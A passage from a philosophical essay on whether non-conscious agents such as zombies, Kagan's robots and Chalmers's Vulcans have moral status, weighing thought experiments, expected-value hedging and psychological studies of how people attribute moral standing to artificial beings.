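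Joshua Shepherd, who once defended the consciousness requirement and now doubts it, replies that people have unconscious beliefs and intentions that adjust rationally to one another without introspection. He also thinks that a zombie could have a capacity that works exactly as introspection does in us. The first point is weaker than it looks because those unconscious beliefs belong to conscious people. Smithies allows an unconscious state to count as a belief because of its relation to consciousness, and a zombie's states have no such relation.

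### What each answer does to the comparison

The argument from zombies assumes that the twins differ only in experience. The case is written that way, but if desire depends on experience, removing experience also removes desire. Vulcans, which are conscious but feel no pleasure, pain or emotion, help show why this matters.

| View of desire | Does the zombie have desires? | Does the Vulcan? | What the zombie lacks and its human twin has |
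|---|---|---|---|
| Desire is a causal role | Yes | Yes | Experience |
| Desire requires the capacity for feeling | No | No | Experience and desire |
| Desire requires conscious thought | No | Yes | Experience, thought and desire |

On the causal view, a reader who says that the zombie matters less is judging only its lack of experience. On either of the other views, she may be responding to its lack of desires, and she can't tell from her verdict whether the missing experience or the missing desires made the difference.

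The consciousness requirement could still be true on those views. If a being has moral status only when it has desires, and only conscious beings have desires, then only conscious beings have moral status. But experience would then matter because desire requires it. Someone who accepted the requirement for this reason would have to abandon it if she decided that unconscious beings can have desires, unlike someone who thinks experience matters in itself.

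A reader who thinks desire requires feeling can use the Vulcan case to separate the effect of missing experience from that of missing desires. On her view, a Vulcan has experience but no desires, so if she thinks killing one would be as bad as killing a human, a lack of desires cannot explain her verdict against the zombie. Smithies also thinks desire requires feeling, but he denies that Vulcans have moral status, so his verdicts don't separate the two explanations.

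A reader with no settled theory of desire can judge the case twice, first supposing that the duplicate really wants to live and then supposing that it doesn't. If she gives the same verdict both times, the dispute about desire makes no difference to her. If she would spare the duplicate only if it wants to live, she values preferences even in a being that feels nothing, and she should not cite her second verdict in support of the consciousness requirement.

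### Kagan's robots

Delon says in *Agential value* that, to his knowledge, only Shelly Kagan has considered in any detail whether agency without sentience could give a being moral status. Kagan did so in *How to Count Animals* (2019), with a story about robots. The story puts preferences in the foreground, which helps show how much they matter without experience.

Explorers from Earth find a planet inhabited by metal robots that evolved naturally. The robots reproduce and have families, circles of friends and nations. They have art, music, industry and politics, and they make plans and act on them. Scientists discover that there is nothing it is like to be one of them.

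A scientist from Earth wants to learn how the robots work. She captures a small one, which protests, and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up. The mother begs her not to kill the child and insists that the scientist has no right to treat it as a mere thing. Kagan asks whether it would be wrong to go ahead.

Kagan has "no doubt whatsoever" that it would. He says the robots' lack of sentience doesn't matter to him because they are "full-blown agents" with plans, hopes and ambitions for their own lives.

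Uriah Kriegel gives the opposite verdict. He complains that the story is full of words for experience, such as "desperately" and "angry", and that it relies on our habit of reading feelings into this kind of behaviour. He says someone who keeps the stipulation in mind will see that the scientist is only rearranging metal.

Kriegel's complaint about the wording is fair, but a reader can correct for it by replacing "desperately" with a description of what the mother does, such as offering herself in the child's place, and seeing whether the verdict changes. Kriegel's own phrase about metal needs correcting too, because almost any injury to a person would sound harmless if described as a rearrangement of cells. The next check covers whether readers of either version secretly credit the robots with feeling.

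People with no theory to defend don't all share Kagan's verdict either. A philosopher who presented it in an online discussion predicted that most people in the scientist's position would feel compelled to grant the robots basic rights. One reader replied that, given an assurance that the robots had no experience, it would be right to dissect the child, because the mother would have no state of mind to make worse. Another reader, who was comfortable with the dissection and whose wife was too, guessed that the public would split evenly. The philosopher agreed that only evidence could settle this, and added that people might act differently in front of a pleading robot than they say they would. These comments are too few to show what most people think, but they make the prediction look overconfident.

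Kagan's verdict also depends on a much weaker assumption than saving the robots in the trolley cases does. The scientist would lose only some knowledge by letting the child go, so anyone who thinks the child matters even a little can tell her to stop. The verdict requires only that *w*, the weight of a non-conscious being's life relative to a human's, is above zero. A reader who agrees with Kagan about the child could still send the trolley towards five robots to save one human if she puts *w* below a fifth.

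One reader in the online discussion proposed a harder choice. To cure a disease that will kill thousands of robot children, a scientist must dissect either a robot without experience or one that certainly has it. Most people would presumably dissect the robot without experience, and Kagan might too. That implies that experience counts for something, but it leaves open whether the robot without experience also matters.

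Finally, the story includes the child's mother, so a reader who recoils may be responding to her loss, or to the general rule against taking children from their parents. Kagan's reason is that the robots are agents with plans and ambitions, which describes an adult better than a small child. A reader could test this reason by imagining an adult robot with no family that is halfway through writing a history of its planet and asks the scientist to let it finish.

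### Vulcans, and why Chalmers doesn't extend his verdict to zombies

Chalmers doesn't share Kagan's confidence about beings without experience, but he agrees that goals can matter without feeling. His Vulcans may want to advance science or help the people around them, although nothing feels good or bad to them. He would not kill five of them to save one human, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour of driving.

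Chalmers supports this by imagining someone whose greatest joys and worst pains barely register. If she matters as much as anyone else, it is strange that losing the last trace of feeling should make her matter hardly at all. If she matters only a fraction as much, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he finds monstrous.

Someone who bases moral status on feeling can reply that it depends on the capacity to feel, not on how much a person feels. Even faint feelings give a person something at stake, which a Vulcan lacks, just as a single ticket is enough to enter a lottery. This reply accepts a sharp boundary between faint feeling and none, but any theory that makes a capacity necessary for moral status has a boundary somewhere. The consciousness requirement, for example, has one between the faintest experience and none.

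David DeGrazia imagines angels that are conscious but feel nothing, and that aim to do certain things simply because they are right. He denies that they have moral status, because a being that doesn't care emotionally whether it succeeds seems to have nothing at stake.

Chalmers recognizes that his verdict on Vulcans might extend to zombies. If goals without feeling are enough to give a Vulcan moral status, they might also be enough for a zombie that has such goals. He grants for the sake of argument that zombies have them. Goals without feeling seem to him enough for moral status in a conscious creature, but he has no matching intuition about a zombie. He calls his views on zombies unsettled and is open to the possibility that they have both desires and some moral status.

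He would therefore be cautious in practice. He remarks that even a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies over one chicken. The two options have equal expected value, since a thousand zombies at a thousandth of a chicken each come to one chicken. At the same odds, a planet of eight billion zombies would be worth eight million chickens in expectation. So a reader who refuses to destroy the planet may be nearly certain that zombies don't matter, and her refusal is weak evidence of how she judges them. Her doubt is about morality, and she could have it while being completely sure that the zombies feel nothing.

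### From Vulcans to zombies

Shepherd thinks that anyone who spares the Vulcans should be less confident about the zombies. His argument has roughly this form.

1. A Vulcan matters although it has no feelings.
2. Bare experience does not explain why it matters.
3. The best explanations appeal to the Vulcan's agency, or to its being in touch with things that are worth caring about.
4. Zombies are agents, and they can know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble.
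5. So whoever accepts step 1 has some reason to think that zombies matter too.

For step 2, he uses Andrew Lee's example of a world with one creature whose only experience is of slight brightness. Lee and Shepherd both judge that nothing in this world is valuable in itself. Adding more neutral experiences, such as sounds and textures, doesn't obviously change that.

Shepherd concedes that step 3 does not rule out the view that consciousness gives a mind some special contact with valuable things. He challenges its defenders to explain why a zombie's knowledge of the same things doesn't matter. If they appeal to agency instead, he sees no reason to exclude zombies, since they also have plans and intentions and act on them.

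Some readers can avoid the conclusion by rejecting step 1, as DeGrazia and Smithies do, but they must then accept that killing a Vulcan scientist halfway through her work does her no wrong.

A reader who wants to spare Vulcans but not zombies can say that consciousness and agency are sufficient together, though neither is alone. Shepherd calls this ad hoc, but many things in ethics work this way. A promise, for example, binds only someone who both says the words and says them freely. We can explain why promises need both parts, because the point of promising is to commit oneself. The reader would need an equally good account of why goals need experience to matter morally. Until she has one, her combined view only restates her two verdicts.

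Chalmers can also deny that agency explains the Vulcan case. He imagines "pure thinkers", beings that think consciously about mathematics or philosophy but have no sensations, feelings or motivation to act. He is inclined to say that killing one would be about as bad as killing a human. If so, a conscious being can matter without being much of an agent, and the explanation in step 3 is wrong about Vulcans. But a pure thinker is harder to imagine than a Vulcan, since working on a proof seems to involve wanting to finish it. Chalmers admits it isn't clear whether a thinker with no motivation at all is possible.

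Luke Roelofs proposes a middle position, on which a being has moral status only if it has conscious states that motivate it. That includes Vulcans and excludes zombies. Roelofs defends the exclusion partly by saying that empathy with a zombie is always a mistake, because a zombie claims to feel things that it doesn't feel. Shepherd answers with a zombie version of a Vulcan that asks us to respect its goals but never claims to feel anything.

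A zombie that correctly denies having any experience may well be possible, but it is not a duplicate of a Vulcan. A Vulcan sees colours consciously and would say so if asked, and an exact duplicate would say the same, as Dennett's zimboes do. Shepherd can use such a zombie to argue directly that some non-conscious agents deserve respect, but comparing it with a Vulcan does not isolate experience, because the two also differ in what they believe and say.

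### What we could fail to notice in a zombie

The argument from Vulcans is about consistency. In *Non-human moral status*, Shepherd raises the separate worry that people are badly placed to judge a mind without experience. When they ask whether such a mind contains anything valuable, they look for what is valuable in their own minds, but introspection reveals only what is conscious. So they imagine their own stream of experience removed, find nothing left, and conclude that such a mind contains nothing of value.

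If that is how people conclude that zombies don't matter, they would conclude it even if zombies did matter, so their conclusion would be weak evidence that moral status requires consciousness.

Defenders of the requirement can reply that we know something about unconscious goals because we have some. A man might quickly accept every invitation to the beach because of a wish to be near the ocean that he has never noticed. He feels no longing when he is inland and no gladness when he arrives, so it seems to matter very little whether he gets there. Peter Carruthers, whom Shepherd quotes, thinks intuitions like this may mislead us because conscious people identify only with their conscious desires. They could easily be wrong when they deny that frustrating an unconscious desire harms them.

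The duplicate's wish to see her brother is also very different from the man's. She knows about it, explains it to her friends and plans her week around it. Our unnoticed wishes are cut off from most of our thinking, so our indifference to them is weak evidence that wishes central to a non-conscious life don't matter.

The worry about introspection does not show that zombies matter. We have no introspective access to thermostats either, and nobody thinks this undermines our judgement that they don't matter. Shepherd needs a positive reason to think a zombie is a better candidate for moral status than a thermostat, and he looks for one in theories on which a good life includes knowledge, achievement, friendship and satisfied desires, among other things. Experience accompanies all of these in human lives, but he argues that nobody has shown that they depend on it.

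Shepherd compares two creatures that both lack experience. One resembles a snail, with about 60,000 neurons and only the crudest learning. The other pursues long-term plans, raises children, acquires knowledge and forms caring relationships. Suppose someone could exterminate either one to clear a field for a mediocre music festival. The consciousness requirement protects neither creature for its own sake, but he leans towards protecting the sophisticated one.

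Unlike the zombie and its twin, which differ in experience but not agency, Shepherd's two creatures both lack experience and differ in agency. A reader who would protect the sophisticated creature thinks that something besides experience counts toward moral status.

The sophisticated creature's preferences and agency may not count in the way that moral status requires. Smithies's rainforest is much more valuable than a single weed, and flattening it would be much worse, but on his view doing so would wrong neither the plants nor the forest. The creature could be valuable in the same way, so the reader needs to ask whether exterminating it would wrong the creature or only destroy something valuable.

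Shepherd raises the same question more sharply in his other example, which is based on Klara, the "artificial friend" who narrates Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. He supposes that a being like her has no experience. She has a limited lifespan and desperately wants to do certain things that will help other people succeed. Shepherd thinks it would be wrong to stop her arbitrarily, because her goals are morally good.

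If Klara wants to help ordinary humans, stopping her is bad for them, and that alone could explain why it is wrong. To rule this out, suppose that someone else will give exactly the same help if she is stopped, so the humans lose nothing. Readers who still object think that Klara has a claim to carry out her own plan, while those who no longer object were thinking about the humans.

### Love and respect for agents without experience

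Antill (2024) argues in *Robots and reactive attitudes* that a functionally sophisticated artificial intelligence could be an appropriate object of love even if it lacked consciousness, and would therefore be an appropriate object of moral concern. The argument starts from the reactive attitudes, which are responses such as love, gratitude and resentment that we have towards others as participants in a relationship.

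A critic can question the step from love to concern, since people love houses, languages and old boats, which have no moral status. Antill can reply that reactive attitudes respond to how an agent treats us. A boat has no attitude towards its owner, but the duplicate sits up all night with her brother when he is ill, because he is her brother.

The better reply is that love may no longer be appropriate once we know that the agent feels nothing. Madva's example of Zed, who tearfully thanked a friend during a period without conscious experience, suggests that many people would want the gratitude they receive to have been felt. A brother who found out that his sister had never felt anything for him might still love her, but he might also conclude that the love he thought he was returning had never existed. If love is appropriate partly because the other person can feel it, Antill's argument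 depends on the claim it is meant to defend. Readers who think the sister's conduct was enough to make his love appropriate will not accept this reply, and it is hard to see what further fact would settle the disagreement.

In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen distinguishes moral concern for how well someone's life goes from respect for a rational agent's authority to run her own life, even if she runs it badly. Respect may depend less on the capacity to feel than concern does. Many animals may be owed concern but not respect. He asks whether there could also be beings owed only respect, because they are autonomous but nothing can be good or bad for them.

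That distinction makes the choice of case important. In the trolley cases, readers judge whose death would be the greater loss, and the death of a being for which nothing is good or bad would be the lesser loss even if that being had a strong claim to direct its own life. In Kagan's story, the scientist seizes a being that objects. A reader can therefore save the human and still condemn the scientist without assigning the robot any welfare. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, whom Shepherd also quotes, similarly hold that an artificial intelligence that can't feel pain would have no right not to be caused pain, but might still have a right to freedom because it could make choices and seek goals.

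### Experiments on agency and experience

Philosophers disagree about whether agency counts without experience, and psychologists have studied how other people weigh the two. H. M. Gray and colleagues reported in 2007 that people perceive minds along two dimensions: experience, which covers capacities such as fear, pain and joy, and agency, which covers capacities such as planning, memory and self-control. *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, reports that both were associated with a greater perceived right to protection from harm, but that experience was the stronger predictor.

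According to Theriault and Young (2014), most earlier work had tied moral standing almost entirely to experience. In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argued instead, from a series of experiments, that lay judgements of moral standing depend independently on a being's capacity for pleasure and pain and on the complexity of its thought and way of life. They also suggested that these two cues explain why philosophers have two traditions about moral standing, one for each.

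If they are right, readers of a description that leaves out the duplicate's plans are missing one of the two cues, and their verdicts should become more favourable when an author includes the plans. The suggestion about philosophers could explain why Kagan and Kriegel react so differently to the same robots, but it gives no reason to prefer either reaction, since a cue can influence people whether or not it is morally relevant.

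The two cues also don't distinguish zombies from every conscious being. Sytsma and Machery define experience as the capacity for pain and pleasure, which Vulcans lack even though they are conscious. A participant who gave less standing to a being without that capacity could be agreeing with Bentham, who would deny Vulcans moral standing, or with Chalmers, who would not.

The newest experiments vary autonomy and sentience separately. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 adults read about Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant". In one experiment, some participants read that Corion could turn itself on at any time and had decided to study wind and heat instead of doing its calculations, while others read that it could do neither. In another, some read that it had felt intense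 pleasure at a cool breeze, and others that it had felt nothing. Participants then rated Corion's capacities from 0 to 100 and answered moral questions on scales from 1 to 7.

| Average effect of the description | Autonomous rather than not (254 people) | Sentient rather than not (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| On the capacity described | 12 to 75 | 6 to 69 |
| On the other capacity | Sentience up by about 30 | Autonomy up by about 37 |
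| On how acceptable it is to mistreat robots and AIs (higher means more concern) | Up by about 0.6 | Up by about 0.3, not statistically significant |
| On whether considerations of fairness apply to them | Up by about 0.5 | Up by about 0.4 |

The row on the other capacity matters most here, because participants who read only about Corion's independence also became much more inclined to think that it could feel. Some of their extra concern may have come from that inference, so this experiment cannot show that autonomy raises concern on its own.

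Pauketat and colleagues specified both autonomy and sentience in their third and fourth experiments. In the third, 741 people read that Corion was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. The 200 who read that it was autonomous but not sentient saw the description closest to a zombie. Across all four experiments combined, the researchers found that both capacities increased moral consideration and that sentience increased it more. That fits the idea that agency and experience are both cues to moral status, with experience the stronger.

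The moral questions were about robots and AIs in general, such as whether they "deserve to be treated with respect". The answers don't show whether participants thought Corion itself mattered, let alone whether they thought it would matter as much as a human with the same plans. The sentient version of Corion also had extra moods and senses, so the versions differed in function as well as experience. The result is good evidence that both kinds of description affect people's answers, but poor evidence of what people think about a being they fully accept has no experience.

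Ladak and colleagues compared more features at once. They asked 1,163 people how wrong it would be to harm artificial beings whose profiles varied at random on 11 features. Each person judged 26 profiles. All the features made a difference, and the two most important were the capacities to express emotion and to make moral judgements. Moral judgement belongs to agency on Gray's scheme, so agency again seems to matter a good deal. But the researchers deliberately described only what the beings could be observed to do, so participants who read that a robot expressed emotions were free to decide whether it felt them.

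*Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* comes closer to the trolley cases, because its participants had to choose whom to save from a fire. Each choice was between groups from two imaginary alien species that differed in only a few traits. One group always had ten members. The researchers adjusted the size of the other from one participant to the next, based on earlier choices, to find the size at which the two groups seemed equally worth saving.

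In the first experiment, the choices of 50 participants ended, on average, with ten aliens that could plan for the future weighed against 13.6 that could not. The average was 14.4 for aliens that could make finer visual distinctions. It was only 11.6 for aliens that recognised themselves in a mirror and hid after stealing, although this was the group participants most clearly rated as more conscious. The sequences of choices were too short for the averages to settle, so they indicate which aliens participants valued more, but not how much more.

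The planning result does not clearly show that agency matters apart from consciousness, because participants also rated the aliens that planned about 11 points out of 100 more conscious than those that did not. They thought even the less gifted species were quite conscious. Participants were not choosing between beings that had plans but no experience and beings that had neither.

All these studies share that limitation to some degree. People who learn that a being has plans tend to conclude that it has experiences, and separate experiments found that greater moral concern for a being also leads people to attribute more of a mind to it. Ratings like these are therefore better evidence of what attracts moral concern in everyday life, where plans and feelings occur together, than of which would deserve it if a being had only one. Even a result without this limitation would only show what people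 judge, and it would bear on the consciousness requirement only as far as people's judgements about such unfamiliar beings are reliable, which is what the experiments were supposed to help us decide.

### Mattering less and not mattering at all

The verdict that we should save one human over five zombies holds up fairly well when readers learn what the zombies want. Chalmers grants them desires and still saves the human. Kagan and Shepherd have not rejected this verdict, because their examples concern whether beings without experience matter at all. Experience was also the stronger of the two influences in most of the experiments. A reader who thinks desire requires feeling will also save the human, but she can't tell from that verdict whether experience matters in itself or only because desire requires it.

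The claim that zombies don't matter at all is weaker once their preferences and agency are spelled out. It implies that a scientist may cut up a protesting robot to satisfy her curiosity, and that a whole society of such robots may be cleared away for a concert. Kriegel accepts the first implication, and two readers in the online discussion sided with him, but Kagan finds it horrendous. Shepherd, who used to defend the view that moral status requires consciousness, now leans against the second. Chalmers, whose case for that view relies on zombies more than anyone else's, is unsure whether they have some moral status.

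Kagan's and Shepherd's verdicts are compatible with the fairly modest position that a non-conscious agent has a claim against being killed for trivial reasons, but that a conscious being takes priority when only one can live. Someone who holds this position either gives *w* a value above zero but below a fifth, or thinks that the agent deserves respect even though nothing is good or bad for it. The position fits the weaker form of the consciousness requirement, which concerns full moral status, but contradicts the stronger one.

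## Check whether the reader believes the stipulation

Kagan and Shepherd think that some beings without experience have a claim on us. Their verdicts count against the consciousness requirement only if the people who share them are really judging beings without experience. The robot mother in Kagan's story begs for her child just as a suffering woman would. A reader can remember the stipulation that the robots feel nothing and still half suspect that this one does. A reader who then spares the child for the sake of its feelings is acting as the consciousness requirement recommends.

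### Stories that readers don't accept

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues ran into the same problem with a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt meant the act to be harmless. Only 20% of participants said at first that it was all right, and only 32% did after an interviewer argued with them. Haidt concluded that the others were "morally dumbfounded", meaning that they held on to a judgement without having reasons for it.

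Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that these people had a good reason, namely that they didn't believe the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students largely accepted that the pair would keep the secret, but tended not to believe that nobody would be harmed. In a further study, the researchers could still manoeuvre people with such doubts into declaring themselves dumbfounded, though these people later took it back. After accounting for participants' beliefs about harm and the moral standards they applied, the researchers put the rate of dumbfounding at about zero.

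Twenty-four students are a small sample, but the explanation fits what we know about fiction and belief. Royzman and colleagues cite research in which people had trouble taking in that a cat ate a carrot, even in a story where all cats are vegetarians. They also think Haidt's interviewer made it hard to express doubts. Once he had reminded participants that no harm was done, they would have seemed uncooperative if they kept talking about harm.

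A conversation about robots could go the same way. Someone says it would be wrong to cut up a robot child, her questioner reminds her that the child feels nothing, and she answers that it just seems wrong. She may still doubt that the child feels nothing and have only stopped saying so, even though her answer sounds like an intuition that unfeeling agents matter.

Harm in the story can add to those doubts. In *The Harm-Made Mind* (2013), Ward, Olsen and Wegner found in four experiments that people who saw someone intentionally harm a robot, a corpse or a patient in a vegetative state credited the victim with more of a mind. In one of the stories, a nurse deliberately unplugs a patient's food supply (Association for Psychological Science, *People Attribute Minds to Robots, Corpses That Are Targets of Harm*). Küster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, also found that harm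 increased the mind people saw in artificial beings. Ward and his colleagues think people assume that if a harm seems to occur, someone must be there to experience it. In their fifth experiment, harm reduced the mind people saw in victims who were conscious to begin with.

Kagan's scientist intends to cut the child open, whereas nobody intends the trolley to run away. If the effect carries over to these cases, Kagan's story makes readers more likely to see a mind in the victim. His robots could attract more sympathy than Chalmers's zombies partly for this reason, and partly because sparing them requires a smaller sacrifice. But these experiments don't show how many of Kagan's readers think the robots have feelings.

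### A boy who only acts as if it hurts

In the online discussion of Kagan's story, one commenter asked how the robots could possibly not be conscious. Kagan says only that our best science has correctly found that they aren't sentient. The commenter could believe this of a system that looked up its replies in a giant table, but found it hard to take seriously about robots like Kagan's without knowing exactly what they lacked.

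To show how much such details matter, the commenter described a case involving pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but don't find it unpleasant. Suppose someone has taught a boy with this condition to act as if pain bothered him. He cries out, pleads for it to stop and avoids whatever causes it, and people who don't know his history can't tell that he is acting. He and an ordinary girl both need surgery, and his operation would hurt an ordinary child more than hers will. There are only enough painkillers to remove the pain of one operation, and each extra dose does less good than the last.

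Each extra dose of painkiller helps less than the last, which would normally be a reason to share. But the commenter thinks the girl should get all the painkillers as long as we are almost certain of the boy's condition, however painful his operation would be for anyone else.

The commenter expects people to find the boy's cries easier to dismiss than the robot's, even though the boy is much more like an ordinary child, because his story explains why he doesn't suffer. He didn't react to pain in the usual way until someone taught him to, and his heart rate or stress hormones may still not match his cries. Kagan's readers have only the scientists' word that the robot doesn't suffer. The explanation in the boy's story doesn't make the absence of suffering more probable, since Kagan stipulates that the scientists are right, but it does make it easier to believe. Someone who dismisses the boy's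 cries but not the robot's may therefore be responding only to how well each story explains the absence of suffering.

The philosopher who started the discussion replied that the two cases also differ in what the victims care about. The boy presumably doesn't care about his pretended pain, whereas the robots care about each other as much as unconscious things can. The philosopher would find the boy's case less clear if the boy constantly worried about missing out on the painkillers and gave up other things he cared about to get them. The commenter answered that a strong enough commitment to pretending could explain even that. The boy might then be worse off for learning that he had failed to convince us, but that would be a different kind of harm from pain.

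I think the philosopher has found a flaw in the comparison. The boy's story both adds an explanation and removes the caring, so it can't show that the explanation alone changes anyone's verdict. It also isn't about moral status, because the boy is conscious and matters as much as the girl. The only question is whether his cries are a reason to give him painkillers. The commenter admitted that giving scarce painkillers to the girl doesn't commit anyone to operating on the boy without them when they are cheap. A fairer test would explain why Kagan's robots feel nothing but leave their love for their children unchanged.

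### Explaining the absence

The philosopher suggested several such explanations, each based on a different theory of consciousness.

Global workspace theory holds that a mind is conscious when its specialised parts communicate through a shared central store. If the parts of a robot's mind sent messages directly to one another instead, the theory implies that the robot would have no experience. The philosopher saw no reason why it couldn't still make decisions as we do. The commenter doubted this because a robot that does many sophisticated things flexibly probably needs something like working memory, which might itself be a global workspace.

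Higher-order theories hold that consciousness depends on representing one's own mental states. A robot that never did this could still have many of our concerns. The commenter found this easier to accept, but pointed out that such a mother, if asked whether she cared about her child, might say no or not understand the question. She might see that her child wanted things but be unable to apply the idea of wanting to herself. Kagan's mother makes angry speeches about her child's rights, so this robot could not easily take her place in the thought experiment. In Dennett's terms, the robot is a simple zombie rather than a zimbo, and it would differ from its human counterpart in self-knowledge as well as experience.

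According to integrated information theory, whether a system is conscious depends on the fine detail of its structure, so two systems could have the same broad organisation even if only one was conscious. The commenter thinks this theory is badly mistaken. On the commenter's reading, it also implies that consciousness is so common that any brain with feedback loops would have some, and that a robot without such loops would need an impossibly large brain to be intelligent.

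Each explanation changes how the being works, which brings back the dilemma about looser duplicates. A reader who learns that the robots' minds have no shared workspace has a reason to believe that they feel nothing, but she may also react to that difference itself. The third kind of explanation changes the least. If only the fine structure differs, the robots can keep their plans, attachments and knowledge of their own minds, so a story meant to be convincing should use an explanation like this.

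An author can't give an explanation of this kind for an exact physical duplicate, because nothing in its brain differs from its twin's. The author could say instead that the laws connecting brains with experience don't hold in the duplicate's world. That would satisfy a reader who already thinks there are such laws, but it would mean little to one who thinks experience is just something the brain does.

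### What a small doubt can do

Even a reader who nearly accepts the stipulation may act on their remaining doubt. The commenter compared the robots with insects and spiders. Many people would give up very little for a spider but still carry it outside, perhaps because they think it might feel something.

Chalmers has a different doubt about his planet of zombies. He says that in practice he would kill the chicken rather than the zombies, even if he were certain that the zombies weren't conscious, because he isn't sure enough that zombies don't matter to risk a moral disaster. An author who stipulates that a being has no experience can't also stipulate that it has no moral status, since the case is supposed to help us decide that.

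If the chance that zombies matter as much as chickens is one in a thousand, as in the previous section, a planet of eight billion zombies easily outweighs the chicken. A reader who hedges this way would save the chicken only if she put that chance below one in eight billion. Hardly anyone is that sure of a moral theory, so nearly everyone who reasons this way will save the planet.

The same doubt doesn't change the choice between saving five zombies and saving one human. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as humans, saving five has an expected value of 0.005 human lives. Doubt alone would lead her to save the zombies only if she put that chance above one in five.

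Doubts about experience and doubts about morality add up. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that Kagan's robots feel as we do, whatever the story says, and that if they don't, there is still a 0.1% chance that they matter as much as we do. (These figures are invented.) The expected weight of a robot's life is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021

of a human life, nearly all of it from her doubt about the stipulation. She would send the trolley towards five robots, whose lives come to about a tenth of a human's. She would also stop the scientist, because satisfying someone's curiosity isn't worth a fiftieth of a child's life. So a reader who is 98% sure of the stipulation and 99.9% sure of the consciousness requirement gives the same verdict as Kagan. If people who accept the requirement would stop the scientist anyway, the fact that many readers would stop her is weak evidence against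 the requirement.

Kagan himself isn't hedging, since he says he has no doubt that dissecting the child would be wrong although it feels nothing. A reader who is hedging isn't sure that the child feels nothing, so she thinks the scientist is reckless, like a man who fires a rifle into a shed that is probably empty. If the shed turned out to be empty, she would think that he had taken a terrible risk but wronged nobody inside. We can ask readers whether they think the scientist wronged the child or only took a terrible risk.

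Some people will object to any multiplication of tiny chances by enormous numbers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) discuss a similar calculation in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. If each of the world's about 10 quintillion insects had a millionth of our capacity for pleasure and pain, and moral concern were proportional to that capacity, insects would together count for as much as 10 trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. The paper doesn't take sides between accepting that insects should come first and treating that conclusion as absurd enough to refute a principle that leads to it. Someone who saves the chicken could likewise be rejecting the multiplication, so her choice doesn't show that she is certain about zombies.

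They also point out that "err on the side of caution" doesn't help until we say which error we most want to avoid, because when a human is on the other track, sparing the zombies also gambles with that person's life.

### Sparing a zombie for other reasons

A reader can also refuse to harm a zombie without thinking that it has, or might have, any claim on her. The commenter said that dissecting something that cried out while its mother pleaded could traumatize even someone convinced that neither felt anything. It could also make that person less sensitive to cries, which are usually good evidence of suffering. People who were confident that animals didn't matter in themselves have sometimes condemned cruelty to them for this kind of reason.

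The philosopher replied that such reasons may come to affect beliefs about moral status. People who deal with robots every day, and treat them kindly because doing otherwise is unpleasant, may come to think that robots matter for their own sake. A sincere intuition that an unfeeling robot has moral status could therefore have begun as reluctance to do something horrible.

The remaining reason is derived significance, the kind a rainforest has, which Smithies says people confuse with moral status. He applies this to both Vulcans and the planet of zombies, and argues that we can explain why it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to shorten a drive to work without attributing moral status to the Vulcan.

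Chalmers replies that he reports a different judgement, which is that Vulcans matter about as much as humans and in much the same way. He thinks killing a Vulcan would be about as bad as killing a human, even if we stipulated that it had no consequences for any other being with moral status. This is a good reply about Vulcans, because destroying a rainforest that nobody would ever miss doesn't seem nearly as bad as murder. It doesn't carry over to zombies, since Chalmers has no firm judgement that they matter in the way humans do.

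Chalmers's stipulation also causes trouble for Smithies's account of the planet. Chalmers had already told readers to ignore what the zombies could do for others, so derived significance can explain a reader's wavering only if she fails to follow that instruction. She might well fail, since Royzman's students refused to believe almost the same claim about the brother and sister, that there would be no bad consequences for anyone.

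Removing every effect on conscious beings doesn't remove every reason to spare the planet. Smithies discusses G. E. Moore's comparison of a beautiful world with a heap of filth, neither of which anyone will ever see. He agrees that the beautiful world seems better, and he thinks a world teeming with unconscious life is better than one of rocks and dust, but he denies that anything in either world can go well or badly for anyone. A reader who would save an unvisited planet of zombies, with their cities and music, could be responding to this kind of value, which doesn't derive from us and isn't a sign that the zombies have moral status.

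### Asking separate questions

These reasons can all lead a reader to say "don't kill it", but they respond to different changes in the case.

| Why she would spare the zombie | What should change her mind |
|---|---|
| She suspects that it feels something | A convincing explanation of why it doesn't |
| She isn't sure that moral status requires experience | Fewer zombies, or a greater cost to someone else |
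| She fears what the killing would do to the killer | A death that nobody has to cause or watch |
| She thinks that conscious beings value it | A zombie that no conscious being will ever know about |
| She thinks the world is better for containing it | Something equally beautiful or complex to replace it |
| She thinks that it matters for its own sake | None of these changes, except a great enough cost |

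Only the last reason contradicts the consciousness requirement. The row about cost can mislead, because someone who gives a zombie a small but definite weight will also give way when the stakes are high. We can distinguish her from someone who is only unsure by asking whether killing the zombie for a trivial reason would certainly wrong it or only risk wronging it.

To address the doubt about experience, a story should explain why the being has none, and researchers should then ask readers whether they believed that it has none. Checking that readers remember the stipulation isn't enough, because a reader of Kagan's story who half suspects that the mother is suffering would pass. Royzman's scale from 0 to 100 is a better model, but it is too coarse for very small doubts. Someone who is 99.9% sure will probably write 100, and on a planet of eight billion her remaining 0.1% doubt amounts to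 an expected eight million conscious people. Researchers should therefore let participants choose odds such as one in a thousand or one in a million, and rely less on cases with enormous numbers.

The timing of the question matters too. If participants rate their belief before giving a verdict, the question may create doubts. If they rate it afterwards, they may adjust the rating to justify the verdict, or attribute more of a mind to the victim because they have just read about someone harming it. Researchers can ask half the participants before and half after, and compare the results.

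Permissibility and moral status need separate questions. People could answer yes to "Would it be wrong to dissect the child?" for any of the reasons in the table. "Would the child itself be wronged, or would this be bad only for some other reason?" comes closer to asking about moral status. Researchers could also use Chalmers's stipulation here, by asking participants whether their answer would change if nobody else would ever be affected.

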